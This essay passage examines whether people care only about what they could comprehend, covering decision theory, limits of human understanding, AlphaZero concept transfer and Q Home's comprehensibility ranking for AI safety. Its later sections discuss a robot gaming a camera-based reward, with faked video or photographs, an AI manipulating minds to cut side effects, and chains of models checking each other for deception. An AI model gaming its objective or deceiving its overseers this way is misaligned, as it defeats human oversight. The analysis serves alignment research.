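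Jeffrey's rule shows how this would work for the patient. Let her split the 10% chance of *x* into a 4% chance of "something good", with a utility of 5, and a 6% chance of "something bad", with a utility of −30. The utility of *x* is then

(0.04 × 5 + 0.06 × −30) / (0.04 + 0.06) = −1.6 / 0.1 = −16.

The new medicine now has an expected utility of 7 − 1.6 = 5.4, so she takes the old one.

Vierø also shows how an observer could detect that a person distinguishes between kinds of unknown result. Suppose two options have the same known results in every state but one, and in that state both results are unknown. Anyone who prefers one option to the other must be thinking of a different unknown for each. But the observer cannot tell how many kinds of unknown the person has in mind, because an unknown of middling value is worth the same to that person as some gamble between the best and worst unknowns.

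People can distinguish between unknown outcomes to the extent that they can describe them, even if the description is only "terrible" or "a minor inconvenience". A patient who can describe losing interest in music and losing their sense of direction only as "something bad" has no preference between the two.

This agrees quite well with Q Home's reduction. In the unawareness models, as in Q Home's doctor example, a person can use a general description to care about something they do not understand, but finer distinctions have no content until the person can make them.

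What a person hasn't described is different from what a person couldn't comprehend. Anyone could understand losing interest in music as soon as a doctor mentioned it. The restriction claim covers whatever people *could* comprehend, so under that claim the patient could always have cared about this outcome. Entanglement is the reverse case, because a physicist can list it as an outcome and give it a utility even if nobody can comprehend it. The models deal with gaps in people's lists of outcomes, and they support the restriction claim only where a gap exists because human minds cannot fill it.

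The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson suggest that the difference between known and unknown outcomes may be one of degree. The outcome "success", for example, covers many possible lives that the patient has never pictured, such as one in which she lives to see a grandchild or one in which she takes up the cello. If they are right, every outcome on the list is partly a catch-all, and people normally care about things under general descriptions.

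### When the unknown gets a name

A natural objection is that these distinctions may matter enormously to people once they learn of them. A patient who is a violinist will be horrified to hear what the medicine can do to her love of music, and it seems odd to say that she had no preference about this the day before.

In this example, most of us would say she had one. She already loved music, but it hadn't occurred to her that a medicine might take that love away. Many surprises are like this. The governor's discovery changed his opinion of the bounty, but he had wanted fewer cobras all along. The objection is stronger if the new outcome isn't connected to anything the person valued before, which the models allow.

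Karni and Vierø make two main assumptions about what happens when a person's list grows. The first is that the ranking of gambles among the old outcomes stays the same. The second, which they call "reverse Bayesianism", is that the old outcomes keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the patient considers only the new medicine and gives success a 70% chance, failure 20% and *x* 10%, and then learns about the effect on music. Her new chances might be 63% for success, 18% for failure, 9% for losing interest in music and 10% for anything still unknown. Success would still be 3.5 times as likely as failure.

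In Karni and Vierø's model, a person who discovers something new may then expect further surprises less, more or as much as she did before. For example, as explorers mapped the Earth, there was less of it left to discover, but the discovery of the structure of DNA suggested that biologists had known less than they thought.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. Experiments on the first have had mixed results. Karni and Vierø cite one study that could not reject it and another in which people's attitudes to risk changed after they dealt with incomplete information. The first research team replied that participants in the second study probably still suspected that something was missing, so their attitude to the unknown may have changed instead. Philosophers have both defended and criticised the second assumption. One reason for doubt is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.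 Once the governor has thought of snake breeding, he should greatly lower his odds that the bounty will reduce the number of cobras rather than have no effect.

Neither assumption determines how much the patient will care about the new outcome. Before she learned of it, it was part of *x*, which had a utility of −20. Afterwards, its own utility might be −500 or 3. An AI system faces the same problem when it encounters a situation it has not yet assigned a value. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) proposes giving the new situation a deliberately uninformative initial value.

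London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, add the condition that a rational person's present value for a vaguely described option should equal the value they expect it to have, on average, after they have thought about it in more detail. If the patient expected to rate *x* at −100 once she knew more, she should already rate it at −100.

They use this condition to prove that drawing finer distinctions before choosing is worthwhile, as long as doing so is free and might reveal a difference. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can think only of splitting it or fighting over it. When they consider what splitting it could mean, they realise the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have all of the part they want.

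For example, suppose the arborist values "split the orange" at 5 and can choose how to split it. He thinks it equally likely that every way of splitting it is worth 5, or that there are two equally likely ways, one worth 9 and the other worth 1. The average is 5 in both cases, as the condition requires. But once he has distinguished the two ways, he can choose the better one, so thinking first is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7. The gain comes from being able to choose. A patient who learns of two side effects but can't affect which one she gets will benefit only if the knowledge might lead her to choose a different medicine.

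People can care about what they cannot yet describe, even if they have no preferences that they cannot express. An arborist who hasn't thought of any ways to split an orange can't say which he prefers, but he can expect to have a preference and make the effort to find out what it is. Similarly, a patient can want her doctors to investigate a medicine's unknown side effects before she takes it.

Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that never discovers its mistake. Its members get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual because they believe that otherwise their god would not let the sun rise. The sun always rises, so nothing they see contradicts this belief. They would probably like to know that they could stay in bed, but they have no reason to suspect there is anything to learn.

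London and Mohseni describe the changes they model as a more exact statement of commitments the person already has, and distinguish them from experiences that transform what a person wants. This fits TsviBT's view that people's values were about more than they understood all along. But the proof would work just as well if the patient's later utilities were entirely new, provided that her present ones matched them on average, so it doesn't show whether she cared about the difference between the two side effects before she had heard of either.

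## Whether there could be goods beyond present human understanding

There may be goods that no human being could understand, even with an explanation. These differ from goods a person hasn't considered. A patient who has never thought about losing her love of music can understand the loss as soon as a doctor mentions it. But a chimpanzee will never see what is good about a novel, however long we show it one, and people may be in the same position with respect to goods that some other kind of mind could enjoy. If so, the restriction claim seems to imply that by default we don't care about those goods.

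Whether it implies this depends on the words "in principle", which set aside practical obstacles but not the limits of the human mind. Not everyone agrees that it has such limits.

### Whether people can explain everything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes the main passage, in which Deutsch replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

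Deutsch answers that our brains could fall short in two ways. They might be too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Or we might lack some kind of understanding that no amount of speed or memory could supply. He thinks this second claim amounts to saying that the world is not explicable. He compares it to believing in the supernatural, and says that people who accept a realm only superhumans can explain might as well have kept believing the Greek myths.

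If Deutsch is right, the restriction claim excludes nothing without the word "easily". It would say that people care only about what they could in principle comprehend or optimise, and they could comprehend everything that has an explanation. The claim would allow people to care about a diamond's entanglements, because physicists can explain entanglement. It would also allow them to care about the current value of the number generator in a video game, since a player could run the same algorithm on a second computer to follow it. All of the claim's content would then come from "easily", which only makes people less likely to care about some things than others.

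The second half of Deutsch's argument is weak, however, because an explanation might exist and still be too hard for us to understand. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk and know a good deal about the world, but they will never understand general relativity, even though it isn't supernatural. They would be right to suspect that some truths are permanently beyond them. Nagel thinks we may be in the same position relative to other possible beings. We can say that there are truths beyond us without being able to describe them, because the word "something" can refer to things we can't describe.

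Deutsch could reply that the nine-year-olds are not a fair comparison, because he thinks humans gained the ability to explain things in a single jump and that there is no higher level of this ability. But in another passage quoted in the post, he presents the single jump as a tentative assumption.

The first half of the argument has problems too. One commenter on the post points out that people can carry out a calculation without understanding the result. With an endless notebook and unlimited time, the commenter could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even small inputs give numbers too long to write down in practice, but this would not help the commenter say anything sensible about the answer. Another commenter says that a child in kindergarten could learn the steps of Boolean logic, but would have no idea what they were for and could not work them out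 again after forgetting them.

### Two senses of understanding

The philosopher Colin McGinn's view is nearly the opposite of Deutsch's. McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can never grasp that property with the concepts it is able to form. A dog is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, and to the solutions of several other old problems, such as free will. He thinks these things have natural explanations, but that our minds understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and consciousness doesn't seem to be made of brain cells in that way.

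Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn uses "understanding" to mean both having a true theory of something and finding a theory intuitive. People can have one kind of understanding without the other. They can firmly grasp Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the earth, which is false, and they might have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to anyone. McGinn describes how the head spins when we try to see how grey matter could produce experience. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this is evidence only that the true theory would baffle us, and that we might still discover it.

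Physicists use quantum physics every day, but the computer scientist Conitzer observes in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that they have made little progress in a century towards an intuitive understanding of it. Conitzer takes this as some evidence that people cannot learn to understand everything of significance.

Q Home's test of comprehension is whether people can follow how a thing normally behaves, which doesn't clearly fit either sense. A physicist can use mathematics to predict how measurements on entangled particles will turn out, but Q Home still ranks entanglements last among the five things about a diamond because their logic is too unlike that of everyday objects. So the test seems to depend mostly on what people can follow by ordinary intuition, without aids such as mathematics.

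Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, argues that pessimists about human understanding confuse what a mind can understand alone with what it can understand with help. Few people can reliably multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, but a schoolchild can do it on paper. If help can greatly extend what people understand, we can't infer much about what they could come to care about from what baffles them now.

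### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

Chess provides one of the few direct tests of whether people can learn concepts previously found only in a machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the program for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

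They represented each concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that picks out a pattern in the activity of AlphaZero's neural network. To find one, they took a chess position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same position. They then looked for the simplest *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and *z*⁻ is its activity along the worse one. In other words, they looked for something that AlphaZero's plan has at least as much of as the alternative throughout.

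This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero, saved earlier in its training, could learn from examples and apply to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games accounted for them no better than games between human experts did.

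The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
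|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. With only four players, this is weak evidence about any particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention that some of the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though world champions already do that.

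In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left Black's king slightly exposed, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The players described some of the ideas as "clever" and others as "not natural".

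Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The grandmasters therefore seem to have learned to follow something nobody can define, much as the caveman could follow his spear without atomic theory. They also admired some of the plans, and a player might come to love this style of chess for its own sake, even though nobody could have explained its appeal to that player a few years earlier.

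This is consistent with the restriction claim, which covers everything people *could* comprehend. It also suggests that what people understand now is a poor guide to what they could understand. But it doesn't show that people can learn everything a machine has learned, because the researchers kept only concepts that looked teachable and gave them to the world's best chess players.

What people "could comprehend" depends on which kinds of help count. After their lesson, the grandmasters found the moves without the machine, but a player who uses a second computer to track a game's number generator will need the computer every time. The restriction claim still excludes a fair amount if "could comprehend" includes only what people can be taught, but almost nothing if it also includes whatever a machine can follow for them. The narrower reading is more sensible because people learn nearly everything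 they understand from someone else, whereas owning a calculator doesn't make anyone understand long division.

### Values that we may not be able to appreciate yet

Explaining an experience is different from having it. A scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room could learn all the physics of colour and still not know what red looks like. So even if Deutsch is right that people can explain everything, there may be experiences they could explain but never have, and some of those might be very good.

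In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that there could be goods beyond present human understanding. He thinks the experiences open to humans are a tiny part of those that are possible. Chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, and we may be equally unable to imagine the life of a human with a mind greatly enhanced by technology. Bostrom adds that the best things in such a life may already be among our values.

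To show how this could be true, Bostrom uses a theory by David Lewis, whose method of defining things by their roles has already helped to make the reduction precise. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines values as the things that people would tend to value under ideal conditions. By "valuing" a thing, Lewis means desiring to desire it. An addict may desire a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't desire it. Conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means vividly and completely imagining what it would be like to have it.

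Lewis's theory explains value in terms of our psychology, but it allows us to be wrong about our values. A man who has only heard music through a bad radio may think opera is not worth his time. If he would want to love opera once he knew it properly, opera is already a value for him. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to enhanced minds. If we don't want their pleasures, or even want to want them, that may be only because we lack the faculties needed to become acquainted with them.

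This implies that we could have values now that no present human can comprehend. It can still be consistent with the restriction claim, because that claim is about what people care about, while Lewis defines what is a value for them. The man with the bad radio, for example, doesn't care about opera at all. So Bostrom could be right about our values and Q Home right about what we care about. We need to know what people care about to predict how they will behave, but we may need Lewis's notion to decide what would be good for them.

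### Whether an altered mind shows what we value now

The idea of a disposition raises another problem for Bostrom's suggestion. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that detects when someone is about to touch the wire and instantly sends a current through it. Anyone who touched the wire would get a shock, but the wire is not live now, because the device would have to change it first.

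Suppose a woman called Ines could appreciate a new kind of joy only after a surgeon had rebuilt much of her brain. Afterwards she would be very glad to have it and would want to go on wanting it. But this may be a fact about her rebuilt brain, not about Ines as she is today. A surgeon could presumably also rebuild her brain so that she loved counting blades of grass. If every change to her mind were allowed, everything would be a value for her, including things she would now find pointless or horrible.

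We can't simply forbid changes to the mind, though. Suppose a child born with cataracts has them removed and comes to love the colours of a wood in autumn. It is natural to say that she would always have loved those colours if she could have seen them, since the operation repaired her eyes without changing her tastes.

A reasonable test is therefore whether a change lets a person appreciate something without also making them love it. The cataract operation passes, but the grass-counting surgery fails because it creates the love of counting grass. Enhancement is harder to judge because a new faculty might need new feelings to go with it. Echolocating like a bat might mean nothing to Ines unless the surgeon also gave her a bat's interest in moths. Bostrom claims only that some of the goods of an enhanced life may be values for us now. As far as anyone knows, some of those goods would pass this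 test and others would not.

The goods most likely to pass are extensions of ones we already know, such as deeper friendships or a finer ear for music. This fits Q Home's view that people come to care about difficult things because they resemble easier ones. A good unlike anything in our lives could become ours only if we changed much more, and we would then have less reason to say it had been ours all along.

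### Vampires and ideal advisers

L. A. Paul discusses a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using an example in which you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say it is wonderful in a way that humans can't understand. Paul argues that you can't make this choice in the usual way, by imagining each life and picking the one you prefer, because you can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one. The experience would also change what you want, so even if you hate the idea of drinking blood now, you wouldn't mind it as a vampire.

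Paul thinks that real choices, such as whether to have a first child, can be like this too. People considering having a child can name the outcome but don't know how much they will value it, whereas the patient in the unawareness models can't even list the side effects of a new medicine.

Your friends' reports are some evidence, since if thousands of vampires are happy, you would probably be happy as one too. But they may be happy only because what they want has changed, so their happiness doesn't show that the life suits your current values. Paul suggests that you could decide based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. Humans can understand that wish. Augustine would have recognised it, because he thought curious people love knowing things rather than the unknown things themselves.

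Some philosophers have tried to avoid the difficulty by imagining an adviser. Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. A fully informed version of you would know what it is like to be a human and what it is like to be a vampire, and could tell you which to choose.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised objections to theories of this kind in the 1990s. Sobel pointed out that for some lives, not knowing about other ways of living is part of the experience. Someone who grows up in a strict religious community may find life there satisfying partly because they have never experienced anything else. An adviser who has already lived in Paris and Tokyo can't find out what that life is like for them. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but someone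 who remembers so many lives at once might not have a single point of view from which to compare them.

Rosati argued that people also need particular traits to appreciate particular lives, and that one person could not have all those traits. A very cautious person and a very reckless one will not appreciate the same things about a life at sea. The more we change the adviser so that she can appreciate every life, the less she resembles the person she is advising, and the less clear it is why her wishes should have any authority for that person.

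These objections are especially strong for goods that only a different kind of mind could experience. An adviser who knew the pleasures of an enhanced mind would differ from Ines far more than a well-travelled version of her would. The objections count less against Lewis's definition when we ask only whether one thing is a value, since answering that requires acquaintance with that thing, not with every possible life. But if Ines has to decide whether to give up her present life for the new joy, her adviser needs to know both.

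### Wanting to want finer things

In a comment on *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, TristanTrim wrote that they were not content with what their mind can do and would like to improve it. An improved mind could have "more articulate preferences", and TristanTrim's current preferences would determine which of these to aim for. The improved mind might then want to improve itself further, perhaps without end, and at each step the person would come to care about finer distinctions.

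TristanTrim compared this to the Mandelbrot set, a shape that comes from a very short rule. To find out whether a point *c* belongs to the set, we start with 0 and repeatedly square the result and add *c*. If the results stay within limits forever, the point belongs. When *c* = −1, we get 0, −1, 0, −1 and so on, so −1 belongs. When *c* = 1, we get 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, growing without limit, so 1 doesn't. When we apply this rule to a whole plane of points, the edge of the shape shows new detail at every magnification. Human values might likewise have a short description and still make extremely exacting demands on the world.

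Q Home replied that the restriction claim doesn't measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description. This is a fair answer to the Mandelbrot image alone, because a person can follow the set's short rule without being able to follow every twist of its edge. Q Home answered the argument about self-improvement by saying that the claim "only needs to be true for the current values", and in another comment said it applies only until people start changing their own minds without limit.

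TristanTrim was not entirely satisfied, and had an intuition that wanting certain preferences in the future means already having them. This seems wrong in ordinary cases. Suppose a beginner violinist wants to learn to hear small differences in tone. Her teacher plays the same note on two instruments, and she can't tell them apart. She wants to become someone who prefers one to the other, but she has no preference yet.

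But Lewis's theory partly supports TristanTrim. If the beginner would want to love the better tone once she could hear it, then it is a value for her today. She might act on this by asking the teacher to choose an instrument for her. So Q Home's restriction to current values may not exclude the better tone, because it may be one of the beginner's current values in Lewis's sense even though she does not currently care about the difference. Someone who thinks, as TsviBT does, that human values are provisional would say much the same.

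TristanTrim was mildly hopeful that the process would end at a point where the improved person wanted to stay as they were. If it doesn't end, there may be no final set of preferences that counts as what the person wanted from the start. The person's present wish is a general one, to have better preferences by a standard they accept now, and people can comprehend this wish without knowing where it leads.

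### What ants would want

Conitzer asks what we would do for creatures that understand far less than we do. He imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants want according to the ants' own concepts, and he tells the story through a series of imaginary memoirs by these humans. The ants stand for us, and the humans stand for a superintelligent AI.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. Then the ants begin dying in large numbers from an infectious disease. The humans have no theory of disease because their work for the ants never led them to develop one. They keep helping the surviving ants and are not especially troubled. In a later memoir, the humans have identified the fungus responsible but may take only actions that an ant could recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies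 collapse anyway.

As far as ants want anything, these ants wanted their colony to survive, and they can tell a busy colony from an empty one. They could never comprehend freedom from a fungus, but the antifungal was only a means to the colony's survival, and the restriction claim doesn't cover means. The ants are in the same position as Q Home's patient, who doesn't know how the body works but can understand that "something incomprehensible" will be fatal.

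The last memoir is more difficult because it concerns ends. The humans now run a Council that tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the Council decides that the ants would probably like some of them to travel near the speed of light. Time would pass more slowly for these ants, so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts there is a fact about whether the ants would want this, since to comprehend the offer they "would have to be different from what they are". The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own opinion about what is good for ants.

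The test that applied to Ines applies here too. A cure for the fungus serves something the ants already pursue, and we can see that without altering an ant. An ant that enjoyed the theory of relativity would need a new mind and probably new interests, so we could learn little from its enthusiasm about the ants that exist now. Similarly, goods that only a very different mind could enjoy probably have little bearing on what is good for humans as we are now.

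People can wonder whether there are goods beyond their understanding, which ants presumably can't, and can even hope to enjoy such goods one day. Bostrom and TristanTrim do both. A Council that served human beings could therefore take account of that hope and offer them ways to learn more. It would still have to guess which goods people would be glad to have among those they can't yet imagine.

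## Whether comprehensibility can be measured and used to make AI safer

Q Home wants an AI that carries out limited tasks and leaves alone whatever people care about now. Q Home doesn't want it to guess what people would enjoy if they understood more, as Conitzer's Council does for the ants. But the AI does have to recognise what people care about now, and in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home hopes it could do this by computing how comprehensible each variable is.

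### Scoring variables

To measure comprehensibility, we first choose a few simple properties that make something in the visual field easy to follow. Q Home's example is a green ball, which is easy to follow if it doesn't teleport or abruptly change direction, moves slowly compared with other things in view, and has few distinct parts. We then check how well the behaviour of other variables, including latent ones, fits these properties, and rank them from the most comprehensible variables, V₁, to the least, Vₙ.

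A person's actions are variables too, so we can order them the same way. A variable is easy to optimise if it changes along with a simple action, and harder if only a complicated action affects it.

Q Home applies this to *Super Mario Bros.*, a video game in which the player makes a character called Mario run and jump. Mario's position comes first because it changes smoothly and slowly and responds to simple button presses. Next is an obscure variable that connects an event at one exact pixel to the position of an object somewhere else entirely, measured in fractions of a pixel. To make use of it, a player would have to be accurate to a single pixel. The state of the random-number generator comes last. (Q Home adds the generator for the sake of argument, since the real game apparently has none.)

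In this invented example of how the scoring might work, both variables range from 0 to 99, and pressing right counts as 1, pressing nothing as 0 and pressing left as −1.

| Time step | Button since the last step | Mario's position | Number generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10 | 37 |
| 2 | Right (1) | 12 | 81 |
| 3 | Right (1) | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | None (0) | 14 | 94 |
| 5 | Left (−1) | 12 | 44 |
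| 6 | Right (1) | 14 | 12 |

Mario's average jump is (2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 1.6, and the generator's is (44 + 72 + 85 + 50 + 32) / 5 = 56.6. The correlation between the button and the change in Mario's position is 1, the highest possible, because each change is twice the button's number. The correlation is 0 for the generator. Mario's position is therefore easier to comprehend and to optimise.

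These scores can narrow down what a player might care about, but someone still has to choose among the variables that score well. A rock that never moves has an average jump of 0, so it is even easier to follow than Mario. A hidden counter that goes up by one when the player presses right and down by one when they press left would have an average jump of 0.8 and a correlation of 1. It scores at least as well as Mario's position on both measures, yet no player cares about it. This is consistent with the restriction claim, which doesn't imply that people care about everything they can comprehend.

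Q Home compares the method to a way of cheating at video games. A program lists every number in the game's memory. When the player loses a life, the program discards every number that didn't go down, and when the player gains one, it discards every number that didn't go up. After a few rounds, two numbers are often left, the player's real number of lives and the number shown on the screen. These change together in ordinary play, so the player has to change one and see what happens. An AI that filtered variables by their behaviour might have the same trouble telling a diamond from an image of a diamond.

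Measuring comprehensibility also requires combining several properties into a single ranking. In the appendix to *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home acknowledges that this involves arbitrary choices and loses information, but expects the loss to be small because, on reflection, people's ability to comprehend things doesn't seem to vary in very many ways.

The arbitrary choices can change the ranking, though. Q Home points out that a train is harder to follow than a dog in some ways, because it is fast and very big, and easier in others, because it has no brain and runs on a track. Suppose we give the train 5 points of difficulty for speed and 1 for unpredictability, and the dog 2 and 3. The dog is then easier, with 5 points to the train's 6. If we count unpredictability double, the train is easier, with 7 points to the dog's 8. Q Home doesn't say how to set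 the weights.

### Finding diamonds, painting cars and collecting stones

Q Home wants to solve the pointers problem by using the ranking to find the physical thing that a human concept refers to. An AI would first build a model of the world from only the easiest variables, then a series of models, each allowed slightly harder variables and predicting better than the last. In an early model, a diamond might be a basic object that is hard and bright and stays where people put it. A later model might contain clouds of atoms instead. Q Home expects that a program could match the diamond in one model with whatever most resembles it in the next, because neighbouring models differ only a little. People could then point to the diamond in a model they can read, and the AI would follow the matches to the atoms.

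The ranking is also meant to limit side effects. Someone who asks an AI to paint all cars pink accepts that people will notice the colour. But an AI told to change as little else as possible might interfere with people's eyesight so that they don't notice. Q Home would allow effects that easy variables can explain and, by default, rule out those that only harder variables can explain. Under this rule, the AI may put spots of paint on the cars, but it may not arrange water droplets in the air to create a rainbow-like illusion of pink cars. A pink car is allowed to affect someone's mood because they see it, but not to have some strange subliminal effect on their mind.

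The third use is to stop an AI from gaming its objective. Q Home imagines a superintelligent robot that people want to put stones in a pile, but that is rewarded for appearing on camera to collect them. The robot could earn the reward by carrying stones, which involves only easy variables such as the positions of the robot and the stones. It could also hack the cameras to produce fake video, but that would require manipulating much harder variables. Q Home concludes that a robot that sticks to easy variables can't cheat, provided that people chose the objective with minimal competence and the robot's surroundings are fairly stable.

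But some ways of cheating are simple. The robot could hold a photograph of a large pile in front of each camera. Moving a photograph is no harder to follow than moving a stone, so the ranking gives no reason to forbid it. Q Home could say that anyone who relied on cameras that a photograph can fool chose a bad objective. But then much of the safety comes from choosing a good objective rather than from the ranking.

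Q Home mentions another warning sign, which works better here. If someone else hacks the cameras, collecting real stones stops affecting the reward, and the robot can notice and report this. The same thing happens once photographs are in place. A robot that stopped whenever its ordinary work no longer affected its score would catch both kinds of cheating, whether simple or complicated.

Useful work sometimes requires hard variables, too. Q Home suggests that people could permit them in particular places, for example if the robot has to hack an enemy's cameras to steal the enemy's stones. Medicine would need many such exceptions, because almost any drug works by changing molecules. People couldn't use the ranking to decide which molecular changes to permit, because a cure and a poison can be equally hard to follow.

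### From Einstein to the village idiot

None of this helps much if nobody can read the AI's best model of the world. Q Home therefore proposes a chain of AI models, each slightly simpler than the last, and illustrates it with Einstein. We clone Einstein and simplify the clone's brain a little. If the clone believes in things that don't exist, or in things that would take Einstein too long to check, we discard it and make another. Once a clone passes, we simplify that one, and continue until we reach a village idiot, who represents an AI simple enough for people to inspect by hand.

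Each clone then checks the slightly cleverer one above it. It only needs to know whether a change would harm what it values and whether the change is necessary. Like the patient who can't follow medicine, it doesn't need to understand all of its neighbour's thoughts. Q Home argues that if no clone can deceive the one below it, the most capable clone, which would have at least human-level intelligence, can't deceive the least capable one.

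Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and others had already suggested training a series of gradually more complex AIs, each with its own program for reporting the information it holds. The main difficulty was that there might be fundamentally different ways of predicting the world, with no small step from one to the next. Q Home thinks one could use the restriction claim to prove that such gaps needn't occur, because people can order variables by difficulty without sudden jumps.

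A proof would matter a lot because small risks add up along a chain of checks. If each of 100 checks had an independent 1% chance of missing a deception, the chance of all of them working would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Q Home has given no proof and lists several further conditions. Translating each model into the ranked variables must take little computation, the cleverest model must not need variables harder than Vₙ, and finding a sound clone must not take impractically long. Q Home describes the procedure as conceptually simple but doesn't present it as practical.

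### Whose idea of simple?

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, objected that how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. If humans and the AI use different languages, the AI might do something that is simple in its language but very complicated in ours.

Smoothness has this problem too. Suppose a toy train runs steadily round a circular track. If we record its position as an angle, the number rises to 359 degrees and then drops to 0, so the train seems to jump. If we instead record its distance from two walls of the room, both distances change smoothly.

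Q Home replied that there are many scales of complexity, but humans and the AI share them all, so we can use any of them. Q Home proposes starting with properties that people definitely find easy and relaxing them gradually. Q Home expects this to capture every variable that matters to human values long before the properties describe things that the best mathematicians and physicists can't understand, because people rarely need advanced physics to live a good life.

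This answer is reasonable for things people can see. Everyone would describe the toy train by where it is in the room, and the designers could require the AI to do the same. But it is much less clear how to describe a stranger's happiness. Nobody knows what units to measure it in, so nobody can say whether it changes smoothly.

Q Home quotes a similar example from the published results of a competition for ways to get AI systems to report what they know. If an AI represents the world as a list of sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the list but may completely change what it describes. Q Home thinks the ranking could be used to prove that a suitable measure of continuity avoids this problem, "unless something really weird is going on", in which case the AI should alert people. This proof doesn't exist yet either.

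Steiner also objected in a comment that what is easy depends on technology. An AI that started with no technology could probably manipulate human minds before it could rebuild the industry that makes pink paint. If we count paint as easy because shops sell it, the AI may switch to holograms, or to manipulating minds, once the technology for those is as easy to get.

Besides arguing that technology has not deeply changed human values, Q Home distinguished three cases. If a technology is as hard to comprehend as manipulating minds, the AI should either not build it or keep its workings almost perfectly isolated from people. If a technology is easier to comprehend but needs more resources, people can let the AI use those resources. People have also invented things that affect them in complicated ways, such as drugs, but that doesn't mean the AI should invent similar things.

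These replies separate price from comprehensibility, so a hologram doesn't become acceptable just because it gets cheap. But comprehensibility can also change. A hologram that baffles one generation might seem as ordinary as a mirror to the next. Q Home would have to decide whether the ranking changes with people's habits and, if so, whether the AI may influence those habits.

Steiner thought an informal measure made it too easy to reach hopeful conclusions. Q Home agreed that it was too early to accept the argument, but thought it was original and plausible enough to deserve attention.

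### Separating a pattern from noise

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested in another comment that Q Home was looking for the Kolmogorov structure function. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. We can also describe a string *x* in two parts, by first describing a set *S* of strings that includes *x* and then saying which member of the set it is. The second part takes about log₂|*S*| bits, where |*S*| is the number of strings in the set. The structure function gives the smallest possible second part when the first can be no longer than α bits:

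*h*(α) = min log₂|*S*|, over all sets *S* that contain *x* and have *K*(*S*) ≤ α.

For example, take a string of 1,000 zeros and ones in which every second digit is 0 and coin tosses decided the rest. If the description of the set must be very short, the best we can do is "all strings of 1,000 digits", and we then need 1,000 bits to pick out our string. If the description can be a few bits longer, we can add that every second digit is 0, and we then need only 500 bits to pick out the string. After that, no pattern is left, so removing another bit from the second part adds about one bit to the description of the set. The function thus separates the pattern in the string from the noise, much as Q Home separates what people can comprehend from the noise around it.

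Q Home thought the structure function might help to measure the complexity of different kinds of models. But the proposal also needs a way to find the same object in two models, and Q Home didn't see how the function could provide one. For example, if the string is a long video of dogs, a program that describes a set of similar videos might simulate atoms, and the dogs would be stable clouds of atoms in the simulation. The structure function relates the length of the program to the number of videos in the set, but it doesn't identify which atoms make up the dogs.

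Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the framework can represent two different descriptions that fit the same data. This is true, but Q Home needs to match the parts of the descriptions, and two programs can produce the same set of videos even if their parts are completely different.

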